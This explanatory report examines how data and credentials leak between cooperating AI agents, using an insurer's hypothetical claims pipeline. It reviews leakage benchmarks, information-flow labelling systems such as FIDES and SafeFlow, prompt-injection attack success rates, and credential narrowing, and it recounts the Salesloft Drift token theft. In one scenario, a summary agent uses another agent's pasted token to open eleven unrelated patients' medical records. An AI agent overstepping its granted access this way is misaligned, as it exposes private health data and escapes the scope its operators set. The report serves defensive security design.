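All five models date from 2024, but newer models don't necessarily leak less. Ogundoyin and Ikram adapted 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios by adding agents that weren't permitted to receive the protected data, then checked whether the data reached them. It did in 57 to 66% of runs with GPT-5-mini, depending on how the agents were connected, and in 9 to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the original five models, fell between them at 21 to 24%. These rates aren't comparable with AgentLeak's 68.8%, which counts any message containing a forbidden field.

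Gemini's average is low, but its rate varied widely by type of data. It forwarded structured identifiers, such as dates of birth and account numbers, in less than 4% of cases, but internal notes in 36% and criminal histories in 64%. This matters to the insurer because a diagnosis written out in a sentence is more like the notes and histories than the identifiers.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) found relatively low leakage across 936 tasks in agents running on more recent models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6). It also ran each task five times and found leaks that a single run had missed. An insurer's agents may process similar claims every day, which gives them many more than five chances to leak data.

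The choice of framework may matter as much as the model. El Yagoubi and colleagues found similar leakage rates in four frameworks and concluded that the whole field shares the problem. But Ogundoyin and Ikram tested one model in eight frameworks and measured leakage from 0.3% with Google's agent toolkit to 43% with AutoGen. Some of the low rates are weak evidence of safety, because agents in those frameworks often garbled the private values or replaced them with others.

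### Is it a leak if the data stays inside the company?

One could object that most of what AgentLeak counts is harmless. The intake agent and the summary agent belong to the same insurer, run on its systems and serve the same department. If one sends the other information about a claimant's epilepsy, no outsider learns of it, and few people would call it a breach if two claims handlers shared the same information.

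El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by distinguishing three levels of harm. At the lowest level, an agent shares more data than the task requires, which violates the principle of data minimisation even if the data goes no further. At the next level, the risk grows because the data is now in more places, where a log may preserve it or a compromised agent may read it. At the highest level, the data actually reaches someone who has no right to it. AgentLeak mainly measures the lowest level, and the researchers don't claim that every such case is a breach.

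The lowest level can still have legal consequences. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and to build that limit into their systems. American health privacy law has a "minimum necessary" standard. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, unnecessary sharing between agents may already break such rules, although they consider the legal status of messages between agents unsettled.

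The objection is right about the 68.8% figure, which is not a breach rate and depends on how strictly the experts defined the allowed sets. One passage in the paper uses an even stricter definition, under which all vault data is unauthorised for sharing between agents, so even necessary messages would count as leaks. A company that trusts all its agents equally and secures its logs could reasonably accept much of this sharing.

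The insurer isn't in that position, because one of its agents publishes to another company. Before the epilepsy diagnosis reached the dashboard, it passed through a message to the summary agent and an entry in shared memory. Both exchanges would be acceptable under the objection, and neither was a breach, but without them the reporting agent would not have had the diagnosis to disclose.

### Facts that no agent stated

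The roofer's diagnosis passed down the chain as a single fact. A recipient can also combine several agents' answers and infer something that none of them stated.

Suppose a small firm's manager can question the agents of the company that insures its staff. One agent reports that the firm's 12 insured employees made $31,000 in mental health claims last year. After one of them resigns, a different agent reports that the 11 remaining employees made $4,000 in mental health claims that year. Neither total names anyone, but the manager knows who resigned and can subtract to learn that this person claimed $27,000 for mental health treatment. A rule against reporting on groups smaller than ten would have allowed both answers. To prevent the disclosure, the insurer would have to compare the second answer with the first, and neither agent has both.

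Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage when someone can deduce a secret only by combining two or more answers. If one answer is enough, they call it inference. Statisticians have long restricted the publication of totals for the same reason. With agents, different programs may give the answers on different days to different people.

Patil and colleagues (2025) formalised the problem for multi-agent systems. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's summary, an adversary uses harmless answers from several agents to reconstruct an attribute that none of them disclosed. Prompting the agents to reason step by step before answering blocked only 31 to 39% of these reconstructions.

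Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in their own runs with Qwen3-32B and found none. They checked 172,949 pairs of agents to see whether combining what the two agents had seen would reveal a secret that neither had alone. A judge model flagged 503 pairs. On inspection, 443 contained no evidence of the true secret, and in the other 60 one agent had already seen the whole secret.

The two results are compatible. Patil and colleagues studied an adversary who deliberately combines answers, while Ogundoyin and Ikram looked at material that happened to accumulate during ordinary work. Many AgentLeak secrets, such as account numbers, are also hard to deduce from other information. For most of the insurer's data, copying from agent to agent is the more likely failure. Combining answers becomes a serious risk where agents publish figures about small groups, which is what the partner's dashboard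 is for.

### A limit on leakage along a chain

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) examines how much the last agent in a chain can reveal if each agent reveals only a little of what it knows. The paper uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much one learns about *Y* by observing *X*. For example, learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit of information.

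In their model, *N* agents work in sequence. Agent *i* has some private information *S*ᵢ and passes an output *O*ᵢ to the next agent. Each output reveals at most ε*ᵢ* bits about that agent's own secret. If the secrets are independent of one another, and earlier secrets affect later agents only through the messages passed along, then:

*I*(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + 2εₙ₋₁ + εₙ

The subscript *n* marks the last of the *N* agents. The left side is how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together. On the right, each agent's allowance is weighted twice as heavily as the next agent's. With four agents that each reveal at most 0.1 bits, the limit is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.5 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that limits on individual agents can't control the privacy of the whole chain, and that the earliest agents need the strictest limits.

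The formula is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that leakage really doubles at each step. Under slightly stronger assumptions, a standard argument gives a much lower limit. Rewriting a message can't add information about a secret the writer never saw, so the final output reveals at most εₙ about the last agent's secret, and no more about the earlier secrets than the previous agent's output did. Applying the same reasoning back along the chain gives a plain sum, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, which is 0.4 bits in the example and gives the early agents no special weight. This requires each agent's other inputs to be unrelated to the secrets and to the earlier messages. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that leakage grew with the length of the chain in their experiments, but a plain sum also grows as agents are added.

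The insurer's chain doesn't meet these conditions. The summary agent can look up the claim file, which concerns the same accident as the medical record, so its other inputs are closely related to the secret. The intake agent's allowance isn't small either, because its job is to pass on medical facts, and its message about the roofer includes the diagnosis.

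## What controls can follow data from one agent to the next?

The insurer's filters missed the roofer's diagnosis because they check wording, and the wording changed from one agent to the next. Information-flow control instead tracks where text came from. Software attaches a label to data at its source, copies the label onto whatever an agent writes after reading that data, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. Dorothy Denning published the method's mathematics in 1976, and *SPA* (2026) credits Bell and LaPadula with the basic rule for secrecy, that sensitive data should not flow to a destination without authority to receive it.

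### How labels combine

Labels can follow the usual classification levels in order, from public through internal and confidential to restricted. The operation ⊔, called a join, picks the stricter of two labels, so internal ⊔ restricted = restricted. If an agent has read *x* and *y* before it writes *z*, then:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

A label can also be a list of permitted readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both. An agent may send a text only if every recipient is on the text's list.

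The join is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, a model's output must carry the labels of all its inputs. The software around the model holds the labels, so the model can't lose them while summarising, which is how the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests lost written rules.

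Suppose the partner's dashboard accepts nothing stricter than confidential. With labels, the roofer's claim moves through the chain like this:

| Step | What the agent has read | Label on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent writes to the summary agent | Claim form (confidential), medical record (restricted) | Restricted |
| Summary agent writes to shared memory | The intake agent's message (restricted) | Restricted |
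| Analysis agent reports a trend | Several hundred summaries, some of them restricted | Restricted |
| Reporting agent tries to post the trend | The trend (restricted) | Restricted, so the dashboard refuses it |

The dashboard blocks the post whether it mentions epilepsy, a probable seizure or a neurological condition. For this to work, shared memory has to store a label with each entry, because a single label for the whole memory would restrict every summary as soon as one was restricted. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, stores a label with each entry.

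### When everything becomes restricted

After the storm, the partner asks how much hail has added to the cost of roof claims. The answer requires only dates, places and repair bills, but the analysis agent reads 400 summaries, three of which mention injuries described in medical records. Its answer, a single dollar figure, is therefore restricted, and the dashboard blocks it. Every later report is blocked too, until somebody approves a release or the agent restarts without the restricted text.

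The sentence about the cyclist's knee has the same problem. Even when the summary agent found the news on a saved web page, it had already received the intake agent's message about that claim, which drew on the medical record. The sentence is therefore restricted whether it came from the page or the record, and the dashboard blocks it even when it is permitted. To distinguish the two cases, the insurer would need an agent that handles the public page without having read anything medical.

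Researchers call this spread of strict labels "label creep." *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much of it a company could avoid by arranging its agents differently. The simulated agents, which used no language models, worked through tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. The researchers counted how many calls ended up sensitive.

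Across nine arrangements of five agents, labels spread less when more pairs of agents could communicate directly (a rank correlation of −0.96). An agent that only relays messages picks up every label that passes through it. With four sensitive calls in each task, a hub connecting all the agents added about five percentage points of sensitive calls compared with direct communication, while a hierarchy added four and a ring added three.

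Dividing the work among more agents also helped, as did giving only a few of them the sensitive tools. But direct links are hard to monitor because connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement prevents label creep entirely, so a company also needs a way to lower labels.

The insurer could still gain a lot by sending property claims and injury claims through separate summary and analysis agents, so that no agent handles hail figures together with medical records. Limiting each credential to a single claim would also help, because an agent can't pick up a label from a record it can't open.

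### FIDES: hiding data from the agent that handles it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces label creep by withholding some data from the model. Each data item has one label for secrecy and another for trust. The trust label is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Before every tool call, software compares the labels with the tool's policy.

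When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task requires reading the contents, a second model without tools reads them and puts its answer in a new variable. FIDES can limit that answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which a company may decide is safe to reveal.

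This could allow the hail report to go ahead. If each summary put repair costs and medical causes in separately labeled fields, the analysis agent could add up the costs while the medical field stayed in a variable.

FIDES offers a formal guarantee called explicit secrecy. If the same sequence of tool calls runs on two databases that differ only in their secret data, the public results must be identical. The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of calls. If the analysis agent posted a warning only in weeks when epilepsy claims rose, the partner could learn something from the timing, even if the warning contained only public facts.

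Costa and colleagues rejected the stronger property of noninterference because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram say that FIDES enforces noninterference, which overstates its guarantee.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals from AgentDojo. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data mainly affected how much useful work the agent could do. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

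| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance. GPT-4o also had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models may do better.

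These results are less relevant to the insurer than they seem. Each test involved one agent and an attacker, and FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and with labels that good, one would expect no attacks to succeed.

Kolluri and colleagues, who built on FIDES, use a policy that lets an agent send data if either every recipient may read it or the agent decided to send it without having read anything untrusted. The second condition makes sense against attackers, because a disclosure that no outsider influenced is probably intentional. But at the insurer it would let the diagnosis through whenever all the text the agents had read came from trusted sources, so the insurer would have to enforce the check on recipients every time.

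In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers can set the highest level of confidentiality that a tool accepts. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If the insurer's developers forgot to label the medical records database, the diagnosis would reach the dashboard with a public label and pass the check. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and confidential would be safer but would block more harmless work. Microsoft has asked developers for their views on making untrusted the default.

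### Who may release restricted data?

Lowering a label is called declassification. The agent sending the data is a poor choice to decide when to do it. The insurer's reporting agent, for example, has only the finding it must post. A claims manager could decide better if the approval prompt listed the sources behind the finding, which it currently doesn't.

People who see too many approval prompts start approving without reading. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average. With labels, it had to ask only when a check failed, and the average fell to 32.4. FIDES needed 18.8. In a test with o4-mini, an agent that was told about the labels and policies could plan around them, which cut approvals from 36.8 to 19.2. It also completed slightly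 fewer tasks. The counts assume that a person would have approved each action.

The insurer, by contrast, would probably see more approval prompts at first. Its reporting agent asks for approval only when a report's layout changes, so labels would add a prompt for every report that draws on an injury claim.

How much an approval covers also matters. Kolluri and colleagues let a user vouch for an untrusted document once, so an agent working through a ten-item to-do list needs one approval instead of ten. They deliberately left out the equivalent for secret data because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. A claims manager who approves one hail figure for one partner releases only that figure. If the manager instead lowered the label on the whole summaries, later reports could also use the line about the roofer's seizure.

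Software can handle some releases. The insurer could have it lower the label on cost totals that cover at least 50 claims and use no medical field. The software would also have to compare each total with earlier ones, so that nobody could learn the cost of a smaller group of claims by subtracting one total from another.

A model can help check less predictable text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model call that receives only the protected records and the proposed output. The rest of the agent's conversation can't directly influence this call, but the model can still miss a paraphrase of the records.

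### SafeFlow: labels based on meaning

FIDES depends on someone labelling the data sources. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help assign the labels by interpreting the user's request, along with keyword matching and information about each tool. The standard set has seven labels. Two mark sensitive data and credentials, four mark risky actions such as sending data outside, and one marks text that tries to override the agents' instructions.

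SafeFlow's software copies the labels along every message, handover and rewrite, and holds back any irreversible action until it has examined the whole workflow. For example, one agent reads a configuration file, a second extracts an access token from it, and a third prepares an email to an outside address. Each step looks plausible alone, but together they would send a credential out of the system, so SafeFlow discards the email. It releases an action only if the task requires it, the target is authorised and no forbidden path leads to it. The model can point to evidence, but it can't remove a label by giving an explanation.

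Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 69.3% of the workflows without a defence, and in 12.7% with SafeFlow. With the best of three other defences, which checked only the prompt and the next action, attacks succeeded in 27.5%. SafeFlow wrongly blocked 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark, and added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

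Another experiment measured the effect of following data between agents by letting only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to another. The attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, although each agent's own actions still received the same checks. In a separate audit, 68 of 86 harmful workflows passed step-by-step inspection and failed only when SafeFlow examined the whole workflow.

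The system fails if the logs don't connect the agent that read the data with the agent that sends it, because the two events then look unrelated. It also fails if the model doesn't recognise sensitive text. When information about authorisation is missing, the system can hold back a legitimate email.

All the harmful workflows began with a harmful request or malicious content, and the insurer's chain has neither. A request to summarise cost trends for a partner contains little that would lead the model to assign a sensitive label. SafeFlow can also take labels from the data that agents retrieve, which might catch the roofer's diagnosis, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it on accidental leaks.

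### How the structure of a team changes who receives data

A company could decide case by case whether the next recipient may have the data, instead of relying on a label that records where the data has been. To see how much recipients matter, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran their 485 AgentLeak scenarios in six team structures that differed only in how many unauthorised agents were added and how the agents were connected. The main experiment used the model Qwen3-32B and the LangGraph framework. The table shows how often protected data reached an added agent when there was no attack.

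| Structure | Agents | Scenarios in which data reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with one worker | 2 | 0% (no added agents) |
| Coordinator with six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 4 | 45.6% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 7 | 44.1% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

With the strongest attack, the figure for the hierarchy rose to 52.2%. Surface leakage, the share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel, stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in all six structures. A larger team therefore didn't leak in many more scenarios, but the leaks reached more agents.

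The first row shows 0% because the two-agent team had no added agents for data to reach. Protected data still reached some recipient without permission in 84.3% of that team's scenarios. By the paper's definitions, that figure shouldn't exceed surface leakage, so the two measures probably count disclosures differently, and their absolute levels are uncertain. The comparison among the five larger structures is more informative. The way the agents were connected made a difference of about 15 points, while going from four to ten fully linked agents made almost none.

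The ranking depends on the framework. In AutoGen, the hierarchy exposed data to added agents in only 24.7% of scenarios, while fully linked teams did so in up to 37.5%. In that hierarchy, data reached an added agent in 2.8% of runs if it had to pass through an intermediary and 34.0% if there was a direct link. In LangGraph, an intermediary made no such difference (60.3% and 55.9%). Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that AutoGen's agents have to repeat a value in each new message and often fail to, whereas LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state. The insurer's shared memory works more like LangGraph's shared state.

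Disclosure also depended on how agents talked to each other. In a related test with scripted conversations, an agent disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns in which another agent asked it to confirm a specific value, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind.

### RECONS: deciding by recipient

RECONS, the sanitiser that Ogundoyin and Ikram built, intercepts what an agent writes before anyone else receives it. It works in three steps:

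1. **Detect.** Pattern matching, software that recognises names and similar entities, and a language model look for sensitive values.
2. **Decide.** A policy determines whether this recipient may have this value. If so, the value passes unchanged.
3. **Transform.** RECONS replaces an account number with an encrypted number in the same format and a name with a consistent pseudonym. It rewrites a diagnosis in vaguer terms, and deletes anything it can't safely change.

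The researchers tuned the system on 80 scenarios and tested it on the other 405. Those 405 scenarios contained 34,884 occurrences of protected values across the six structures. Without a sanitiser, 96.7% of the forbidden disclosures reached someone who lacked permission. Presidio, in the table below, is an open-source tool that removes standard types of personal data.

| Method | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures kept |
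|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS let through slightly more forbidden data than blanket redaction, which removes every sensitive value it detects. It kept more permitted data, but the evidence for this is weak because only 303 of the occurrences were permitted and the difference comes from 10 of the 405 scenarios. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted disclosures survived with no sanitiser, which is hard to explain because nothing should have removed them.

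The version in the last row used the same list of permitted fields for every recipient. It kept all the permitted data and let through only about half a percentage point more of the forbidden data, which suggests that most of the benefit didn't come from knowing the recipient. AgentLeak's interceptor also had a list of permitted fields, so it resembles this version more than the blanket redaction that Ogundoyin and Ikram associate with it.

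Knowing the recipient matters when an agent that is allowed to receive a field passes it to one that is not. In tests on the 80 tuning scenarios, the fixed list let through 50 of 2,092 such forbidden disclosures, and the rule based on recipients let through none. In all of these cases, RECONS had detected the value and could identify the recipient.

Detection was the main weakness. Of the 10,116 forbidden disclosures that remained, 95.5% involved values that RECONS never detected, so the later steps couldn't act on them. Most of the others were in channels that didn't identify a recipient. RECONS still let through 55.7% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as internal notes and diagnoses like "probable seizure", compared with 23.3% of identifiers and other values with a fixed format.

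Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried withholding data from an authorised agent if that agent had any path to an unauthorised one. The rule would have blocked 14 of the 17 permitted disclosures in the test, so they left it out. It has the same weakness as label creep, because it restricts data based on what an agent could do with it, even if the agent never passes the data on.

### Choosing between labels, recipient rules and redaction

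The published tests don't allow a direct comparison of the designs, because Costa and colleagues measured attacks on single agents, while Ogundoyin and Ikram measured leaks between agents, with and without attacks. But the designs need different information, which largely determines how each one fails.

| Design | What it needs to know | What it misses | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The classification of every source, and everything each agent has read | Data from sources with missing or wrong labels; hints in an agent's choice of actions | Harmless reports by agents that have read restricted data |
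| Recipient rules | Which values are sensitive, who will receive them, and who may | Values the detector doesn't recognise, especially reworded ones; recipients it can't identify | Permitted data when the policy is wrong or incomplete |
| Blanket redaction | Which values are sensitive | The same unrecognised values | Most permitted disclosures of sensitive data |

Labels suit the partner's dashboard because the insurer allows nothing from a medical record to go there. A detector that misses half of all reworded diagnoses can't enforce that rule, while a label doesn't depend on the wording. RECONS would also have particular trouble here because a post to the dashboard is a tool call. It found no recipient for tool calls and fell back on its list of permitted fields, which left 43.9% of forbidden disclosures in that channel.

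Recipient rules work better inside the claims department. The summary agent needs to know about the roofer's broken wrist, but a label can't separate the injury from the epilepsy because both come from the same restricted record. A recipient rule can let the injury through and remove the unrelated epilepsy diagnosis if the detector recognises it. Blanket redaction would remove both, which may be acceptable in a log that developers use only to find software faults.

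## How do credentials come to reach further than the task, and how can they be narrowed?

Credentials determine what an agent can read or change, while labels and recipient rules control data the agent has already read. The intake agent's token gives it access to every medical record for a day, which is far more than any single claim requires.

### How scope grows

Shared accounts are a long-standing cause of overly broad credentials. Suppose ten of the insurer's customer service agents sign in to the policy database through one service account (an account for a program rather than a person). The account needs every permission that any of the ten needs, so an agent that only answers questions about renewal dates can also cancel policies. If one does, the database log records the account but not which agent used it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute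 of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of the same loss of accountability when employees share their passwords with agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

Delegation can also give an agent more access than its task needs. An orchestrator delegating one small job can pass its own token to a sub-agent unchanged. This takes no extra programming and lets the sub-agent do everything the orchestrator can. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe this as common practice in agent frameworks. Both work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents.

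Permissions also accumulate over time, which security specialists call entitlement creep. For example, a finance department that finds a batch of duplicate payments may let an agent reverse payments for a week. Nobody removes the permission afterwards, because removing it might break something and leaving it causes no visible trouble.

Finally, a credential made for one pipeline can end up in another. A developer who builds a fraud-detection pipeline may start by copying the claims pipeline's configuration, including its access key, and the key works in the new pipeline too. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may find a forgotten credential and use it.

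### Every call carries a valid token

The summary agent finds two different dates for the same operation and asks the intake agent which is right. The intake agent pastes its token into the reply so that the summary agent can check. The summary agent's claim-file lookup tool can also fetch medical records if the call includes a token for them, so the agent uses the intake agent's token to check the date.

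An hour later, the token is still in the summary agent's working text when the agent has to summarise an unusual spinal operation. The agent uses the token to open the records of eleven other people who had such an operation, to learn what it involves, although it isn't working on any of their claims.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary agent's allowlist | The name of the tool | The lookup tool is on the list |
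| Summary agent's output filter | The finished summary | It contains no names or policy numbers |
| Summary agent's step limit | The number of steps so far | 16 of 20 |
| Medical records database | The token's signature, expiry time and scope | It is genuine, valid until 6 p.m. and opens any record |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take the requested action. The database here does neither well, because it confirms that somebody issued the token and that the token covers the record, but not who is presenting it or for which claim.

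A stricter per-agent check would have stopped the intake agent from sharing the token. Access tokens usually have a recognisable format, so a filter on the agent's messages could find them far more reliably than it finds a reworded diagnosis. Better still, the harness could hold the token and attach it to calls, so the model never has the text to paste. Even then, the summary agent could ask the intake agent to open the eleven records and report their contents.

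### The confused deputy

If the intake agent agrees, the database receives an ordinary request from an authorized agent using its own token. The summary agent then obtains information it has no permission to read, even though the intake agent never shares its token.

Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. A deputy is a program that acts for others while holding authority of its own, and it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose the file where it wrote debugging output, and one user chose the computer's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote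 the billing records.

Hardy proposed that whoever names a file should also supply the permission to use it. A name and permission combined this way are called a capability. At the insurer, the summary agent would have to send its own authorisation with each request, and the intake agent would use that authorisation instead of its own token to open the record. The database would then refuse the eleven requests.

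Language models are prone to this confusion because they receive both requests and data as text, which also makes prompt injection possible. Most research on confused deputies in agents concerns prompt injection attacks, but at the insurer, a request from one helpful agent to another is enough to cause the confusion without an attacker.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers took data from hundreds of companies using tokens issued for Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers could connect Drift to their Salesforce databases through OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an app access to an account without sharing a password. Salesloft held the resulting tokens.

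The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment and took the tokens. These details come from Salesloft's statement about an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to reach customers' Salesforce data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

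Salesloft issued an alert on 20 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift Email, which the revocation did not cover. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

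This was a deliberate theft, and the attackers took the tokens from a cloud environment without manipulating Drift's language model. As in the insurer's case, the calls looked legitimate to the systems that received them. Victims couldn't detect the theft because all the activity came through an app they had already approved, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) adds that customers who enabled Drift had made the safety of their Salesforce data depend on Salesloft's cloud, and that most had probably never thought of it that way.

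It is harder to tell which control would have prevented the theft. Shorter-lived access tokens might have helped little, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. Tying each token to a secret key would have helped only if the attackers couldn't also reach the key. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the cloud environment or why it kept the tokens there. Narrower permissions would have limited what each token could retrieve, whoever held it.

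### Ways to narrow a credential

Token exchange replaces a shared token with a new one for each recipient. The usual standard is RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020. Before handing over a task, an agent presents its token to an authorisation server and requests one for the next agent. The new token can record the delegation chain: the person who granted the authority, the agent now acting, and any agents in between. If the summary agent had obtained its access this way, the database log would at least show its name beside the eleven records.

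Recording a chain doesn't by itself narrow the scope. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that RFC 8693 only partly supports narrowing, so the insurer would have to configure its server to refuse any request that exceeds the parent token's scope.

With an attenuable token, an agent can add restrictions without contacting a server, and nobody further along can remove them. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of signatures. The issuer computes the first signature from a secret key *K* and the token's identifier. Each restriction *c*ᵢ, called a caveat, then produces a new signature from the previous one:

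*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

HMAC is easy to compute with the right key and infeasible to reverse. A holder receives the caveats and only the latest signature. It can add a caveat such as "only claim 4417" by computing the next signature, but it can't remove a caveat it received, because it would need an earlier signature that it can't recover. A service that knows *K* recomputes the chain and checks that the signature matches and that the request satisfies every caveat. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding a secret that could also create one.

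Attenuable tokens such as macaroons prevent an agent from widening the authority it receives, but don't require it to narrow that authority before delegating. An agent can still pass on its token unchanged, which gives the recipient the same authority.

Binding a token to its holder stops anyone else from using a copy. The token contains the fingerprint of a cryptographic key that stays with one agent's software, and the caller has to prove it has that key. Two standards for this are mutual TLS, which proves possession when the connection opens, and DPoP, which attaches a signed proof to each request. If the intake agent pasted a bound token into a message, the summary agent couldn't use it because it wouldn't have the key.

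This works only if the agents have separate identities. If the insurer runs all four agents under one service identity, they share the key, and the database can't distinguish between them. The SPIFFE framework gives each running program its own cryptographic identity and automatically replaces the credentials that prove it at intervals.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake can continue. A ten-minute token would have expired before the summary agent looked up spinal operations. It would not have prevented misuse within those ten minutes, when a fast agent can open many records. NIST observes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents but don't always realise that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived.

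Revocation cancels a token before it expires. It must also cancel every token derived from that one. Agents often queue work, so a sub-agent may start its part after somebody has cancelled the whole task, and it will still run if only the orchestrator's token was revoked.

All of these controls depend on an enforcement point outside the model that checks each call. If the model decides whether an action is within scope, anyone who can mislead the model can also widen the scope. Surapani and colleagues argue that the check should happen at each tool call rather than at the start of a session, since an agent may choose its tools and their arguments long after it receives the credential.

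### One token through three handovers

Suppose the insurer replaces its day-long tokens with a new token each time a claims handler accepts a claim. The handler can open every claim in the department. For claim 4417, authority passes from the handler to the intake agent, then to the summary agent, and finally to a sub-agent that compares dates.

| Holder | Scope | Lifetime | Further handovers allowed |
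|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Read and edit all claims in the department | Working day | Not limited |
| Intake agent | Read the medical record and claim file for claim 4417 | 1 hour | 2 |
| Summary agent | Read treatment dates and costs in that medical record | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Date-checking sub-agent | Read the date of one operation in that record | 1 minute | 0 |

At each handover, the authorisation server confirms that the new scope is within the old one and binds the new token to the recipient's key. It also adds the recipient to the delegation chain, so the last token lists the handler and all three agents.

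The database now refuses the summary agent's request for eleven other records, because the agent's token covers only claim 4417. If the date-checking sub-agent requests a token for the whole record, the server refuses to issue it. If the sub-agent's existing token ends up in a log, no other agent can use it without the key, and it expires within a minute. If the handler discovers that claim 4417 is a duplicate and cancels it, the server revokes any of the three agents' tokens that have not yet expired.

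The arrangement requires somebody to know in advance that the summary agent needs dates and costs but not the surgeon's notes. When a claim does require the notes, the agent has to request a wider token, which may mean another approval prompt. Narrowing the summary agent's token also doesn't solve the roofer's problem, because it doesn't change what the intake agent writes in its message.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

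Dantuluri and Sundi turn the remedies into eight requirements and judge each one assuming that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. Even then, an agent should not be able to exceed the authority somebody explicitly delegated to it.

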